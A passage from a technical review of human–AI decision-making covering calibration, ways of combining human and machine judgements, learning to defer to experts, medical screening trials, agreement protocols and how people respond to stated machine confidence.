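Yáñez and colleagues call a party calibrated if its accuracy rises with its confidence. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, the study that introduced BrainBench, uses the word in the same way. This is a weaker property than calibration as defined at the start. A machine that is right 60 per cent of the time when it reports 0.80, and 70 per cent of the time when it reports 0.95, would count as calibrated in this weaker sense. That is enough for logistic regression, which can shrink the machine's weight, but not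 for the confusion-matrix rule, which uses the reported probabilities without correcting them.

On BrainBench, the regression was more accurate than a version of Steyvers and colleagues' more elaborate model, and it took seconds on a desktop computer, while the other would have taken 12 or 13 days. The elaborate model may have done worse because it reduced a continuous confidence rating to three levels. On the mildly distorted photographs, the two methods did equally well for pairs of a person and a machine.

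The BrainBench result depends on the neuroscientists and the language models being close in accuracy. Yáñez and colleagues avoided the best models and chose the questions on which the machines' lead was smallest, reasoning that a far superior machine might gain nothing from a partner. Their result shows that somewhat weaker experts can help, but it does not show that neuroscientists would still add anything to the much stronger language models of 2026.

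### Pooling open-ended diagnoses

None of these methods suits a question with tens of thousands of possible answers, such as "What is wrong with this patient?" A confusion matrix would have billions of entries. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, pool ranked lists instead. They used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for doctors, with 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians. Five language models read the same cases and gave five diagnoses each. Their method has three steps:

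1. Match every diagnosis to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for one disease count as the same answer. Matching words was enough for 84 per cent of the physicians' diagnoses and 78 per cent of the language models'. Software that compares meanings assigned the rest to the closest entry.
2. Give each diagnosis a score of 1/r from every list on which it appears, where r is its rank, multiplied by a weight for whoever wrote the list.
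3. Add up the scores and sort the diagnoses by their totals.

Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pulmonary embolism and then pneumonia. A language model with a weight of 1.2 lists pneumonia, heart failure and pulmonary embolism, in that order. Pneumonia scores 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, pulmonary embolism 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and heart failure 0.6, so pneumonia ranks first.

The weights were set using one fifth of the cases and tested on the other four fifths. Each member of the group started with a weight of 1. A correct diagnosis raised a member's weight, and raised it more if the others got that case wrong. Most physicians had seen too few cases for individual weights, so all the physicians shared one.

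Combining one physician with one language model gave better results than either alone, even though four of the five models beat the average physician. Physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49 per cent of cases, and the models did so in 34 to 54 per cent. But when a model missed the correct diagnosis, an individual physician had listed it 30 to 38 per cent of the time, usually in first place. When a physician missed it, the models had listed it 31 to 51 per cent of the time.

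Wrong answers also did less harm than they would on a yes-or-no question, because two parties who misdiagnose a patient can name different diseases, while two who get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer. Physicians and language models made the same wrong first choice less often than two language models did, so correct diagnoses tended to accumulate points while the points for wrong ones were spread across different diseases. Adding one of the two best language models to a physician or a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

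Zöller and colleagues think the improvement is probably an upper bound on what a clinic could expect. Editors had picked the cases partly for their teaching value, which may have left out many routine ones, and every case came as a tidy written summary. The language models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have since surpassed. The physicians also answered without seeing the machines' lists, so the study doesn't show how they would have used the lists.

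### Choosing a method

The confusion-matrix rule is the best starting point when there are few possible answers, the machine is calibrated and labelled cases are scarce. Kerrigan and colleagues compared it with a full logistic regression, which includes their rule as a special case. The regression made slightly fewer errors in some tests but needed far more labelled data.

If designers have a few hundred joint cases and a confidence rating from the person, the small regression that Yáñez and colleagues use is probably better. It doesn't require calibrated inputs, and it partly allows for shared errors. But it has only one weight per party, so it can't represent a reader whose answer of "disease" is stronger evidence than their answer of "clear" unless designers add a term for each answer.

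The correlated model is worth the extra effort when designers want to know the correlation itself, for example to decide whether to add a second reader or a second machine. Pooling ranked lists works when there are too many possible answers for the other methods, but its totals are not probabilities. In the example above, pneumonia's total of 1.7 against 1.4 puts it first among the conditions to investigate, but doesn't show whether it is probable enough to treat.

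## Deciding when to ask the person and how many times

Every question takes some of the person's time, so a system should ask only when the answer could change its decision. It can estimate the value of an answer before asking, using its own inference and a model of how the person answers.

### What an answer is worth

In the scan example, let p be the machine's probability of disease, and suppose that both kinds of error are equally costly. Without the reader, the system reports the more probable answer and is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If it asks the reader and reports their answer, it is right with probability

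0.80p + 0.90(1 − p) = 0.90 − 0.10p.

At p = 0.30, asking therefore raises expected accuracy from 0.70 to 0.87. The gain is (0.90 − 0.10p) − (1 − p), or 0.90p − 0.10, when p is below one half, and 0.90 − 1.10p when p is above one half. It reaches zero at p = 0.11 and p = 0.82, the limits found earlier, beyond which the reader's answer can't change the report.

| Machine's probability of disease | Accuracy without asking | Accuracy with asking | Gain |
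|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.885 | 0.035 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The gain from asking and its cost must be in the same units to be compared. If a wrong answer costs £1,000 and a reading costs £50, the reading costs 0.05 of an error and is worth buying only when p is between 0.17 and 0.77. At p = 0.30, a reading is worth buying if it costs less than £170. Above £350, a reading is not worth buying at any value of p.

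These limits change a lot if one error is worse than the other. If missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the system should report disease whenever its probability is above 1/11, or about 0.09, and the reader's answer can change the report only when p is between 0.012 and 0.31. At p = 0.30, asking reduces the expected loss by only 3 per cent of the loss from a false alarm, because even a "clear" from the reader barely justifies sending the patient home. At p = 0.05, where asking was worthless when the two errors were equally bad, the reduction is about 30 per cent.

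Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, give the general calculation. If u(ŷ, y) is the benefit of reporting ŷ when the truth is y, and c is the cost of asking, the system should ask when

Σₕ p(h|x) × [highest expected u given x and h] − c > [highest expected u given x].

Because the person hasn't answered yet, the sum covers every answer h they might give, each weighted by the person model's forecast p(h|x). In the scan example, the reader will say "disease" with probability 0.31 and "clear" with probability 0.69. The system will be right with probability 0.77 after "disease" and 0.91 after "clear", so the weighted average is the same 0.87.

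### Asking a second expert

The same calculation shows when to stop asking. Suppose a second reader has the same error rates as the first and errs independently. If the first reader says "clear" at p = 0.30, the probability of disease falls to 0.09, which is below the lower limit, so a second reading can't change the report. If the first reader says "disease", the probability rises to 0.77, and a second reading would raise expected accuracy by another 0.05.

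Assuming that two readers are independent is likely to overstate the value of a second reading. Suppose the second reader would repeat 70 per cent of the first reader's false alarms and 90 per cent of the first reader's correct detections. If the first reader said "disease" and the second said "clear", disease would still be slightly more probable than not, so the second reading would have no value.

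The correlated-experts model of Kelly and colleagues allows for such shared errors, so one expert's answer changes its forecast of what the others would say. To choose whom to ask, the system simulates the answers it has not yet collected and estimates how useful each further question would be. In tests, it needed substantially fewer answers than simpler methods while keeping accuracy high. It is designed to predict what the whole group of experts would conclude, so any error the group shares will remain in the prediction.

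### The delegation rule

To be right as often as possible, a system that delegates should hand a case over to the person when

P(h = y | x) > the largest p(y|x).

The left-hand side is the person's chance of being right on a case that looks like this one to the machine, and the right-hand side is the machine's top probability. If asking carries a penalty, the difference must exceed that penalty. In the scan example, the rule gives the same limits of 0.11 and 0.82. With one reader and two possible answers, merging can only return the machine's answer or the reader's, so it does no better than delegation. With more possible answers, merging can do better because it can return an answer that neither of them chose. For instance, a person's answer of "wolf" may make "dog" more probable than "bear", even if the machine has strong evidence against "wolf".

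Whether the machine should hand over a case depends on how likely the person is to get it right, as well as on the machine's own uncertainty. A machine with a top probability of 0.60 should keep a case that the person would get right 55 per cent of the time, but at 0.90 it should hand over a case that the person would get right 95 per cent of the time.

### Training a rejector

A record shows whether the person was right on each past case, but not how likely they were to be right, so the rejector, which decides when to ask them, has to learn that probability. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel called the problem "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), and their method accounts for the errors of whoever receives the case.

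The natural goal is to minimise the number of errors made by whichever party decides. Standard training can't do this directly. A small change to a neural network usually leaves every decision as it was, so the error count gives no indication of which changes would help. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore replaced the count with a smooth loss. Their network gives a score to each possible label and one more score to handing over. A softmax turns these scores into shares q that add up to 1, and the loss on a case is

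−log q(true label) − [person was right] × log q(hand over).

The bracket equals 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. Every case raises the share of the true label, and cases the person got right also raise the share for handing over. The system hands a case to the person when the share for handing over is the largest.

This works because, when the average loss is at its lowest, the largest share always belongs to the option that the delegation rule would choose. At that point, each label's share is p(y|x)/(1 + a) and the share for handing over is a/(1 + a), where a is the person's chance of being right on a given kind of case. For the scan at p = 0.30, a is 0.87, so the shares are 0.16 for disease, 0.37 for clear and 0.47 for handing over. Researchers call such a loss consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising it also minimises the number of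 errors.

Real networks only approximate this minimum, so they can produce impossible estimates. A share of 0.60 for handing over, for example, would imply that the person's chance of being right was 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, instead train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label and another for whether the person will be right, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 1. (The discussion of calibration of the joint system, below, covers how accurate these estimates need to be.) Verma and Nalisnick also point out that Mozannar and Sontag, in practice, changed the weight on the classifier's part of the loss for cases the person gets right. A lower weight focuses the classifier's training on the other cases, but any change in the weight makes the loss inconsistent.

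Later work extends the same idea to several experts, where the system also has to choose who receives the case, as in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022). *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) derives a family of losses for this problem that includes Mozannar and Sontag's loss as the special case of one expert. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) still builds on Mozannar and Sontag's loss.

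A language model used in medicine can also request more evidence before anyone decides. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) scores requests for evidence separately from deferrals to a person, and finds differences between models that a single "abstain" category hides. The cases were synthetic and no clinician had judged which ones should be handed over, so the scores measure how often a model defers but not whether it defers on the right cases.

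### Training the machine for the team

Wilder and colleagues train the classifier together with the rejector, which decides when to ask the person. If the rejector is instead trained around a finished classifier, the classifier's training may have gone toward cases that the person will handle anyway. During joint training, the decision to ask is a fraction q between 0 and 1, and the loss depends on a blend of the prediction made with the person's answer, weighted by q, and the machine's own prediction, weighted by 1 − q. A penalty of c × q is added for asking. If q is close to 1 for some kind of case, errors in the machine's own predictions there add little to the loss, so training improves its predictions on other cases.

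They compared this joint training with the usual procedure of training each part separately. One task was to sort galaxies into five classes, with 10,000 training images and 4,000 test images. The person's answer was one volunteer's label, and the truth was the consensus of more than 30 volunteers. The other task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using 127 slides that pathologists had read under time pressure. The table shows how much joint training reduced the total loss (errors plus the cost of asking) for systems that use the value-of-asking calculation, averaged over different costs.

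| Task | Size of network | Average reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 38.9% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 units | 9.0% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 100 units | 8.9% |
| Pathology | One layer | 4.5% |
| Pathology | Two layers, 20 units | 1.8% |
| Pathology | Two layers, 50 units | 0.03% |

Joint training helped most when the network was too small to do well on everything and had to specialise. For the largest pathology network, the average gain was almost zero, but it rose to 1.7 per cent when a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm.

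The errors also changed as expected. On one class of galaxy, the jointly trained machine made more errors alone than the separately trained one but fewer with human help. In pathology, 68 per cent of the human errors fell in a group containing only 10 per cent of the slides. Joint training cut the machine's error rate in that group from 29 per cent to zero, but added errors on slides that the pathologists almost always read correctly. However, the group contained only about 13 of the 127 slides, and not all the differences in pathology were statistically significant. Both tasks also used logged answers instead of consulting a person live.

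### Delegation in medical screening

Hospitals often can't retrain the machine at all, because regulations or the manufacturer forbid changes to it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, designed a rejector for this situation, called CoDoC. It uses only the score that the existing machine gives each image. To fit it, the designers need past cases with the score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis, and they proceed as follows:

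1. Sort the cases into four groups by whether disease was present and whether the clinicians reported it.
2. Estimate a smooth curve for how common each score is in each group. The smoothing prevents a few unusual cases from determining the rule.
3. At every score, compare how often the clinicians and the machine are right, weighting missed disease against false alarms as the hospital prefers.
4. Hand over at the scores where the clinicians do better, which are usually those in the middle of the range.

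In British breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. On past mammograms from 25,856 women, CoDoC produced 25 per cent fewer false positives than this procedure at the same rate of missed cancers. The average number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

The results for tuberculosis were mixed. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial machines on chest X-rays from Bangladesh. It reduced false positives by 5 to 15 per cent for three of the machines but did not improve on the two most accurate ones. To find out whether a better rule could improve on those two, the researchers let the rejector use up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it directly to the test cases. Even with this unfair advantage, it hardly improved on either machine. The radiologists may still have been right on some X-rays that these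 two machines got wrong, but the machines' scores did not show which ones. Hospitals could run the same check on their own records before adopting such a rejector.

All of this evidence is retrospective. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes the work as purely theoretical and based on historic data. The rejector's estimates of human accuracy come from clinicians who read every case, but clinicians who see only the doubtful ones may read them differently. A system for staging liver fibrosis in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, also tested retrospectively, reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74 to 92 per cent.

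A Spanish trial with 31,301 women, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested delegation in breast cancer screening. A machine cleared low-risk mammograms alone, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Compared with ordinary double reading of the same women's mammograms, this cut radiologists' workload by 63.6 per cent and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But the share of women recalled for further tests rose by 14.8 per cent, which did not meet the trial's safety standard for recalls. Because the radiologists saw the machine's output, the trial can't separate the effect of delegation from the effect of the machine's advice.

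The Swedish MASAI trial used a machine to decide how many people read each mammogram. About 90 per cent went to one reader with AI support instead of two readers. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, this reduced the workload by 44.3 per cent, and the trial found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under double reading. The rate of cancers that appear between screening rounds is a better check on what the readers missed. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), this rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, among almost 106,000 women in the trial.

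Thresholds fitted to old records may also fail on new patients. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system silently at two British screening services, using thresholds set on images from about eight years earlier. The machine would have recalled 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. New thresholds lowered the machine's rates to 6.7 and 10 per cent. A rejector that relies on such a system's scores would face the same problem, although this study did not test CoDoC.

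### Exchanging opinions until both agree

So far the system has needed a model of the person's answers, but the person can instead do part of the combining. Suppose the machine reports a probability of disease of 0.30, and the reader's own impression of the scan favours disease by a likelihood ratio of 8. A reader who updates correctly will reply "0.77", and the machine can adopt that figure without a confusion matrix. If the machine has further evidence that its first report didn't convey, it can report a new probability, and the exchange can continue in the same way.

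The classic result about such exchanges is Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem. If two people start with the same prior, update it by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities for an event, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. These conditions are hard for a doctor and a neural network to meet, because they would need the same prior over everything that either might observe, and both would have to calculate perfectly.

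*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces these demands with a condition on past performance called conversation calibration. The machine and the person take turns stating the probability of disease. The machine satisfies the condition if disease turns out to be present in 40 per cent of the cases where the person has just said 0.60 and the machine replies 0.40, and likewise for every other pair of numbers in every round. The person must satisfy the same condition on their turns. Perfect Bayesian reasoners with a correct prior do so automatically, but others can too.

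If both parties satisfy the condition over a long series of cases, then on all but a fraction δ of them they come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. The final predictions have a lower squared error than either party's initial ones, and longer conversations guarantee larger improvements. This is because a calibrated reply reduces the average squared error by the average squared difference between the reply and the previous statement. As long as the parties differ by more than ε on a fraction δ of cases, every round reduces the error by at least ε²δ. The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so this can continue for at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds.

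Agreeing to within 0.1 on 90 per cent of cases could therefore take up to 1,000 rounds. Real conversations might be much shorter than this worst case, but no radiologist would accept anything close to 1,000 rounds. The limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds for the same values, if the parties exchange recommended actions, such as "order a biopsy", and stop when each considers the other's choice nearly as good as their own. This lower limit does not depend on the number of possible outcomes.

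The person and the machine can also agree without having pooled everything they know. Suppose a patient has a disease if exactly one of two findings is present, each finding is independently present half the time, and the person and the machine each see one of them. Both will put the probability of disease at 0.5 and agree at once, although together they could diagnose the patient with certainty.

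Collina and colleagues show how to convert any predictive model into one that approximately satisfies its half of the condition, whoever the person is, but they can't do the same for the person. They also assume that the model and the person learn the true outcome after each conversation, while in breast screening it can take three years to find out whether a "clear" result was correct. They prove theorems and report no experiments on people.

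Related experiments have used machines on both sides. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language-model agents half of a maze each and had them exchange either a proposed move or probabilities for every move. For three of the four models, stating probabilities was no better than proposing moves. The researchers then used 100 other mazes to learn a correction to the stated probabilities, based on what the other agent had just sent. After four rounds, the correction at least doubled the success rate of agents exchanging probabilities. For one model, much of the improvement came from suppressing two of the four moves, because the right move was down or right 97 per cent of the time. GPT-5 gained slightly more than this suppression could explain. When agents passed on their full responses, including any reasoning, the success rate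 stayed close to zero for the two models tested.

Shi and colleagues also show that exchanging actions can lose information that probabilities would convey. In a theoretical example with three pieces of evidence, agents who exchange only their preferred actions repeat the first agent's choice forever, and in a quarter of cases that choice is wrong given all the evidence.

Designers could try the same kind of correction on a person whose stated probabilities are too extreme, or too close to the machine's latest answer. To learn the correction, they would need past conversations with that person and the true outcomes. The correction would itself be a model of the person, fitted to their replies to the machine instead of their independent answers.

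## Checking the calibration of the joint system

In the scan example, the joint probability of disease is 0.77 when the reader answers "disease". If that figure is calibrated, about 77 of every 100 scans that receive it will show disease. Designers can check this on past cases with known outcomes, as long as they did not use those cases to fit the system.

### Measuring and correcting calibration

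A reliability diagram shows how well a system is calibrated. The designers sort the cases into bins by stated probability, then plot the share that turned out true in each bin against the bin's average probability. A calibrated system's points lie along the diagonal, and points below it mean the probabilities are too high.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between the two quantities:

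ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |average probability − share that turned out true|.

Suppose a joint system has assessed 200 scans:

| Average joint probability | Scans | Share with disease | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.40 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.50 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.07. The larger gap in the middle bin isn't visible in this average, nor is whether the probabilities are too high or too low. Chance also contributes, since even a perfectly calibrated system would have an ECE of about 0.04 on average on 200 scans divided this way.

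The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which Kerrigan and colleagues used. For a yes-or-no question, it divides the log odds by a number T. Designers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on cases they have set aside. With T = 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and one of 0.05 becomes 0.19. Fitting a single number takes few cases, but it only corrects probabilities that are too extreme, or too cautious, at both ends. In the table, the probabilities are too high in the upper two bins and slightly too low in the bottom one. Setting T = 1.5 would improve the top bin but make the other two worse, and the ECE would rise from 0.070 to 0.075. Multiplying the log odds by 0.8 and then subtracting 0.3 works better, because it shifts the log odds as well as scaling them. The three averages become about 0.11, 0.35 and 0.69, and the ECE falls to about 0.03.

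### What a joint probability loses

Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. A predictor is calibrated for a grouping if its prediction for each case is the average rate in that case's group. Predicting the base rate is therefore enough for calibration when all cases form one group, but the predictor has to be ideal when each group contains only identical cases.

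A reliability diagram groups cases only by their stated probability, so it misses errors that cancel out within a bin. It would show no error in the earlier example of 100 scans given a probability of 0.30, where the true rate was 0.50 among the 50 older patients and 0.10 among the 50 younger ones.

Adding the reader's answer only partly solves this. Nalisnick and colleagues assume that people choose each answer at random, with probability equal to their belief in it. A reader who knows the two rates would then say "disease" for 25 of the 50 older patients and 5 of the 50 younger ones. Of those 30 patients, 25 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.10 = 13 are expected to have the disease, so the best joint probability after "disease" is 13 out of 30, or 0.43. After "clear" it is 17 out of 70, or 0.24. Both figures are calibrated on average, but they are too low for every older patient and too high for every younger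 one, with an average error of 0.16.

The joint system received only a one-word answer from the reader, and either group could have produced either answer. A confusion matrix doesn't help, because it averages the reader's answers over both groups. The joint system keeps the machine's calibration because it receives the machine's full probabilities and can distinguish any cases that the machine distinguishes. Nalisnick and colleagues prove this in general for the best possible rule that uses the machine's probabilities and one answer from the person. The joint system loses the person's calibration whenever two of the person's groups have different rates but can produce the same answer and get the same probabilities from the machine.

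This result depends on the assumption that the reader answers at random. A reader who always said "disease" for older patients and "clear" for younger ones would reveal the patient's group, and the joint probabilities would be exactly 0.50 and 0.10. With three or more groups, a yes-or-no answer would again fail to identify the group. Asking for a probability or collecting several answers to the same case would help. The correlated model described earlier uses ratings of low, medium and high confidence. These give more information than a label alone but may not distinguish every group, so designers need to check the model's probabilities in the same way.

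In one simulation, a person and a machine each sorted cases into four groups, and the researchers optimally combined one answer from the person with the machine's probability. The expected calibration error was zero within the machine's groups. Within the person's groups, it was 0.09 when the person's and the machine's information overlapped and 0.14 when it was independent. The error is smaller with overlap because the machine's output then partly reveals which of the person's groups a case belongs to.

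### When the machine is already ideal

The confusion-matrix rule can also make good probabilities worse. Suppose the machine makes ideal use of the image, and the reader sees only the same image. The reader's answer then adds nothing, and the probability of disease should stay at 0.30. The rule still moves it to 0.77 or 0.09, because it treats the answer as new evidence. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the rule will distort an ideal machine's probabilities this way if the person's answers are at all informative. A combination fitted to joint cases can give the person's answer no weight.

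This led them to predict that the best-calibrated machine would give the best joint probabilities only if the person had separate information. They tested the prediction by changing a classifier's temperature and combining each version with human labels. On ImageNet-16H, the set of distorted photographs from the experiment with 145 people, the person and the classifier saw the same pictures, and the best-calibrated version never gave the best combination. Kerrigan and colleagues had found that a calibrated classifier combined better than an overconfident or underconfident one. Both results can be true if the best temperature is close but not equal to the calibrated one. Designers can avoid the issue by choosing the temperature that gives the lowest log loss for the joint system instead of the machine alone.

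To study private information, the researchers used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images that also records each patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. The machine received only the image, and other trained models simulated the person. When the simulated person received only the patient's details, the best-calibrated machine gave the best joint accuracy, ECE and log loss. When the simulated person was a copy of the machine's network, the worst-calibrated machine gave the best joint accuracy. When the simulated person received both the image and the details, as a doctor would, the third-best-calibrated machine gave the best results.

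The pattern also held when the simulated answers were deliberately made worse, for example by adding random errors or overusing one diagnosis. The prediction was correct in 55 of 56 comparisons. But the tests with private information included no real people, and doctors may use a patient's details less consistently than a trained model does.

### How finely a rejector must be calibrated

Delegation avoids the loss from combining, because whoever receives a case decides it alone. The hard part is then the rejector's estimate of how likely the person is to be right.

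Suppose a machine is right on 70 per cent of the cases in each half of a group, while a person is right on 90 per cent of the first half and 40 per cent of the second. A rejector that can't tell the halves apart estimates the person's accuracy at 65 per cent. That estimate is perfectly calibrated, but it leads the rejector to keep every case for the machine, so overall accuracy is 70 per cent. A rejector that could tell the halves apart would send the first half to the person and reach 80 per cent.

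Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a calibrated rejector makes the fewest possible errors if and only if its groups never mix cases that the person should decide with cases that the machine should. Its estimates of the person's accuracy don't have to be precise everywhere. If the machine's top probability is 0.70 and the person's true accuracy is 0.80, an estimate of 0.95 still sends the case to the person, but an estimate of 0.69 wrongly sends it to the machine. They recommend giving the rejector the machine's probabilities as an input, so that it can at least distinguish the cases that the machine distinguishes. Madras and colleagues did this in 2018, but most later systems don't.

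The requirement gets harder to meet as the person's expertise becomes more detailed. A rejector that could track every detail would contain nearly as much knowledge as the person, who might then be unnecessary. If the two halves in the example differ only in something the machine can't observe, such as how ill the patient looks, no rejector can separate them, and the 10 points are unattainable. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combination suits such cases better, since the person's answer already reflects what they saw.

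### Why a calibrated figure may not help its reader

When the machine only advises, the person has to weigh its stated confidence against their own. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume that a rational person becomes more willing to act as either level of confidence rises. They prove that such a person can be unable to make the best decisions, even if the machine is perfectly calibrated.

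Suppose missing a disease is four times as bad as a needless follow-up, so that a patient should have a follow-up if the probability of disease is above 0.20. The machine gives 100 scans a probability of 0.40 and another 100 a probability of 0.70:

| Reader's own suspicion | Machine reports 0.40 | Machine reports 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 scans, 30% diseased | 20 scans, 10% diseased |
| High | 50 scans, 50% diseased | 80 scans, 85% diseased |

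The machine is calibrated, since 40 per cent of the first hundred scans and 70 per cent of the second hundred show disease. But the 20 scans in the upper right might contain a harmless mark that misleads the machine and that the reader recognises. Those 20 patients are the only ones who don't need a follow-up. A reader who follows up a low-suspicion scan when the machine gives 0.40 will also follow up one when it gives 0.70, because the higher figure looks more worrying.

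Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the machine's confidence aligned with the person's if the true rate never falls when one or both figures rise. A person who responds to the figures in the natural way can then make the best decisions. One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, calibrating the machine within several groups of cases at once. Here the groups are the levels of the person's confidence, so the system has to collect that first. A reader with low suspicion would then see 0.30 and 0.10 instead of 0.40 and 0.70. These are already joint probabilities, so a reader who lowers them again for their own doubts counts those doubts twice.

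Some evidence suggests that alignment helps real people. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks, such as dating paintings and guessing incomes. People with advice outperformed the machine on only one task, recognising American cities, which was also the only task with nearly perfect alignment. The tasks differed in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

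*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports a more direct test with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, saw a calibrated machine's confidence and could then change their guess. The researchers varied the alignment by controlling which cards participants saw. Among people whose first guess was wrong, those in the better-aligned versions were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the right choice. But these groups had also seen different cards, so the machine's confidence may not explain the whole difference. Another comparison avoided this problem by keeping the cards the same and using multicalibration to improve the worst-aligned version. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and people's choices improved by only about 2 points.

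Alignment may also make it easier to learn when to trust a machine. Suppose a reader has 4 levels of confidence and the machine has 100. Without alignment, the reader may have to learn the right decision for each of the 400 combinations, but with perfect alignment they need only four thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that, without alignment, the total loss from learning over T decisions can grow in proportion to at least √(400T) in the worst case. A simple learning rule keeps this loss to the order of √(4T log T) when alignment is perfect.

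### Exaggerating the machine's confidence

In some experiments, people did better when the machine's confidence was deliberately exaggerated. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, first recorded how people responded to roughly calibrated advice that was right about 80 per cent of the time. People alone were right 64 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the task, yet they adjusted their answers only about half the time after seeing the advice. The researchers fitted a model of these responses and used it to choose more extreme confidence scores. In tests with hundreds of participants, the exaggerated scores led to better final answers.

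This is consistent with the work on alignment, because the two address different problems. Exaggeration makes people respond more strongly to advice they underuse. It doesn't change the order of the scores, so it could not correct the order in the table above, where the healthier patients have the higher score.

The benefit may also fade with experience. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not tell participants whether individual answers were right. Li and Steyvers (2026) did give feedback in *Learning to Trust*, where 200 people each used a machine's stated confidence to judge 50 times whether it was right. With an overconfident machine, their accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the first ten trials to 87 per cent in the last ten, about the same final accuracy as with an ordinary one. People can therefore correct for an overconfident machine, at least in a simple task with immediate feedback. When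 higher confidence meant that the machine was more likely to be wrong, 44 per cent of people failed to learn the pattern. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

### What users think a language model knows

Chatbots usually give no probability, so users have to judge an answer's reliability from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these judgements with the models' internal probabilities. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

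Participants' estimates had a much higher ECE than the models' own probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people trusted the models too much. People were also worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the participants 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

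The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". To simulate a system whose phrasing matched the model's internal probability, they kept only the responses where the two agreed. Both gaps narrowed, but people's answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants knew too little to find a better answer when they doubted the model. When they rejected its choice, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions.

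These models are now old, and newer ones may express doubt differently. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also reports that explanations tend to reassure people. Participants were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing a machine's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing its explanation, but the explanation left them more confident.

### Prediction sets built by both parties

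A system can also report a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct one. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the person proposes a set first, and the machine then removes unlikely answers and adds ones the person may have missed. The designers choose two error rates, ε and δ. The machine may remove the correct answer from at most a fraction ε of the person's sets that contain it, and must add it to at least a fraction 1 − δ of those that don't.

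The smallest sets that meet both conditions use two thresholds on the true probability of each answer. In practice the machine's estimate takes its place, and past cases supply the thresholds:

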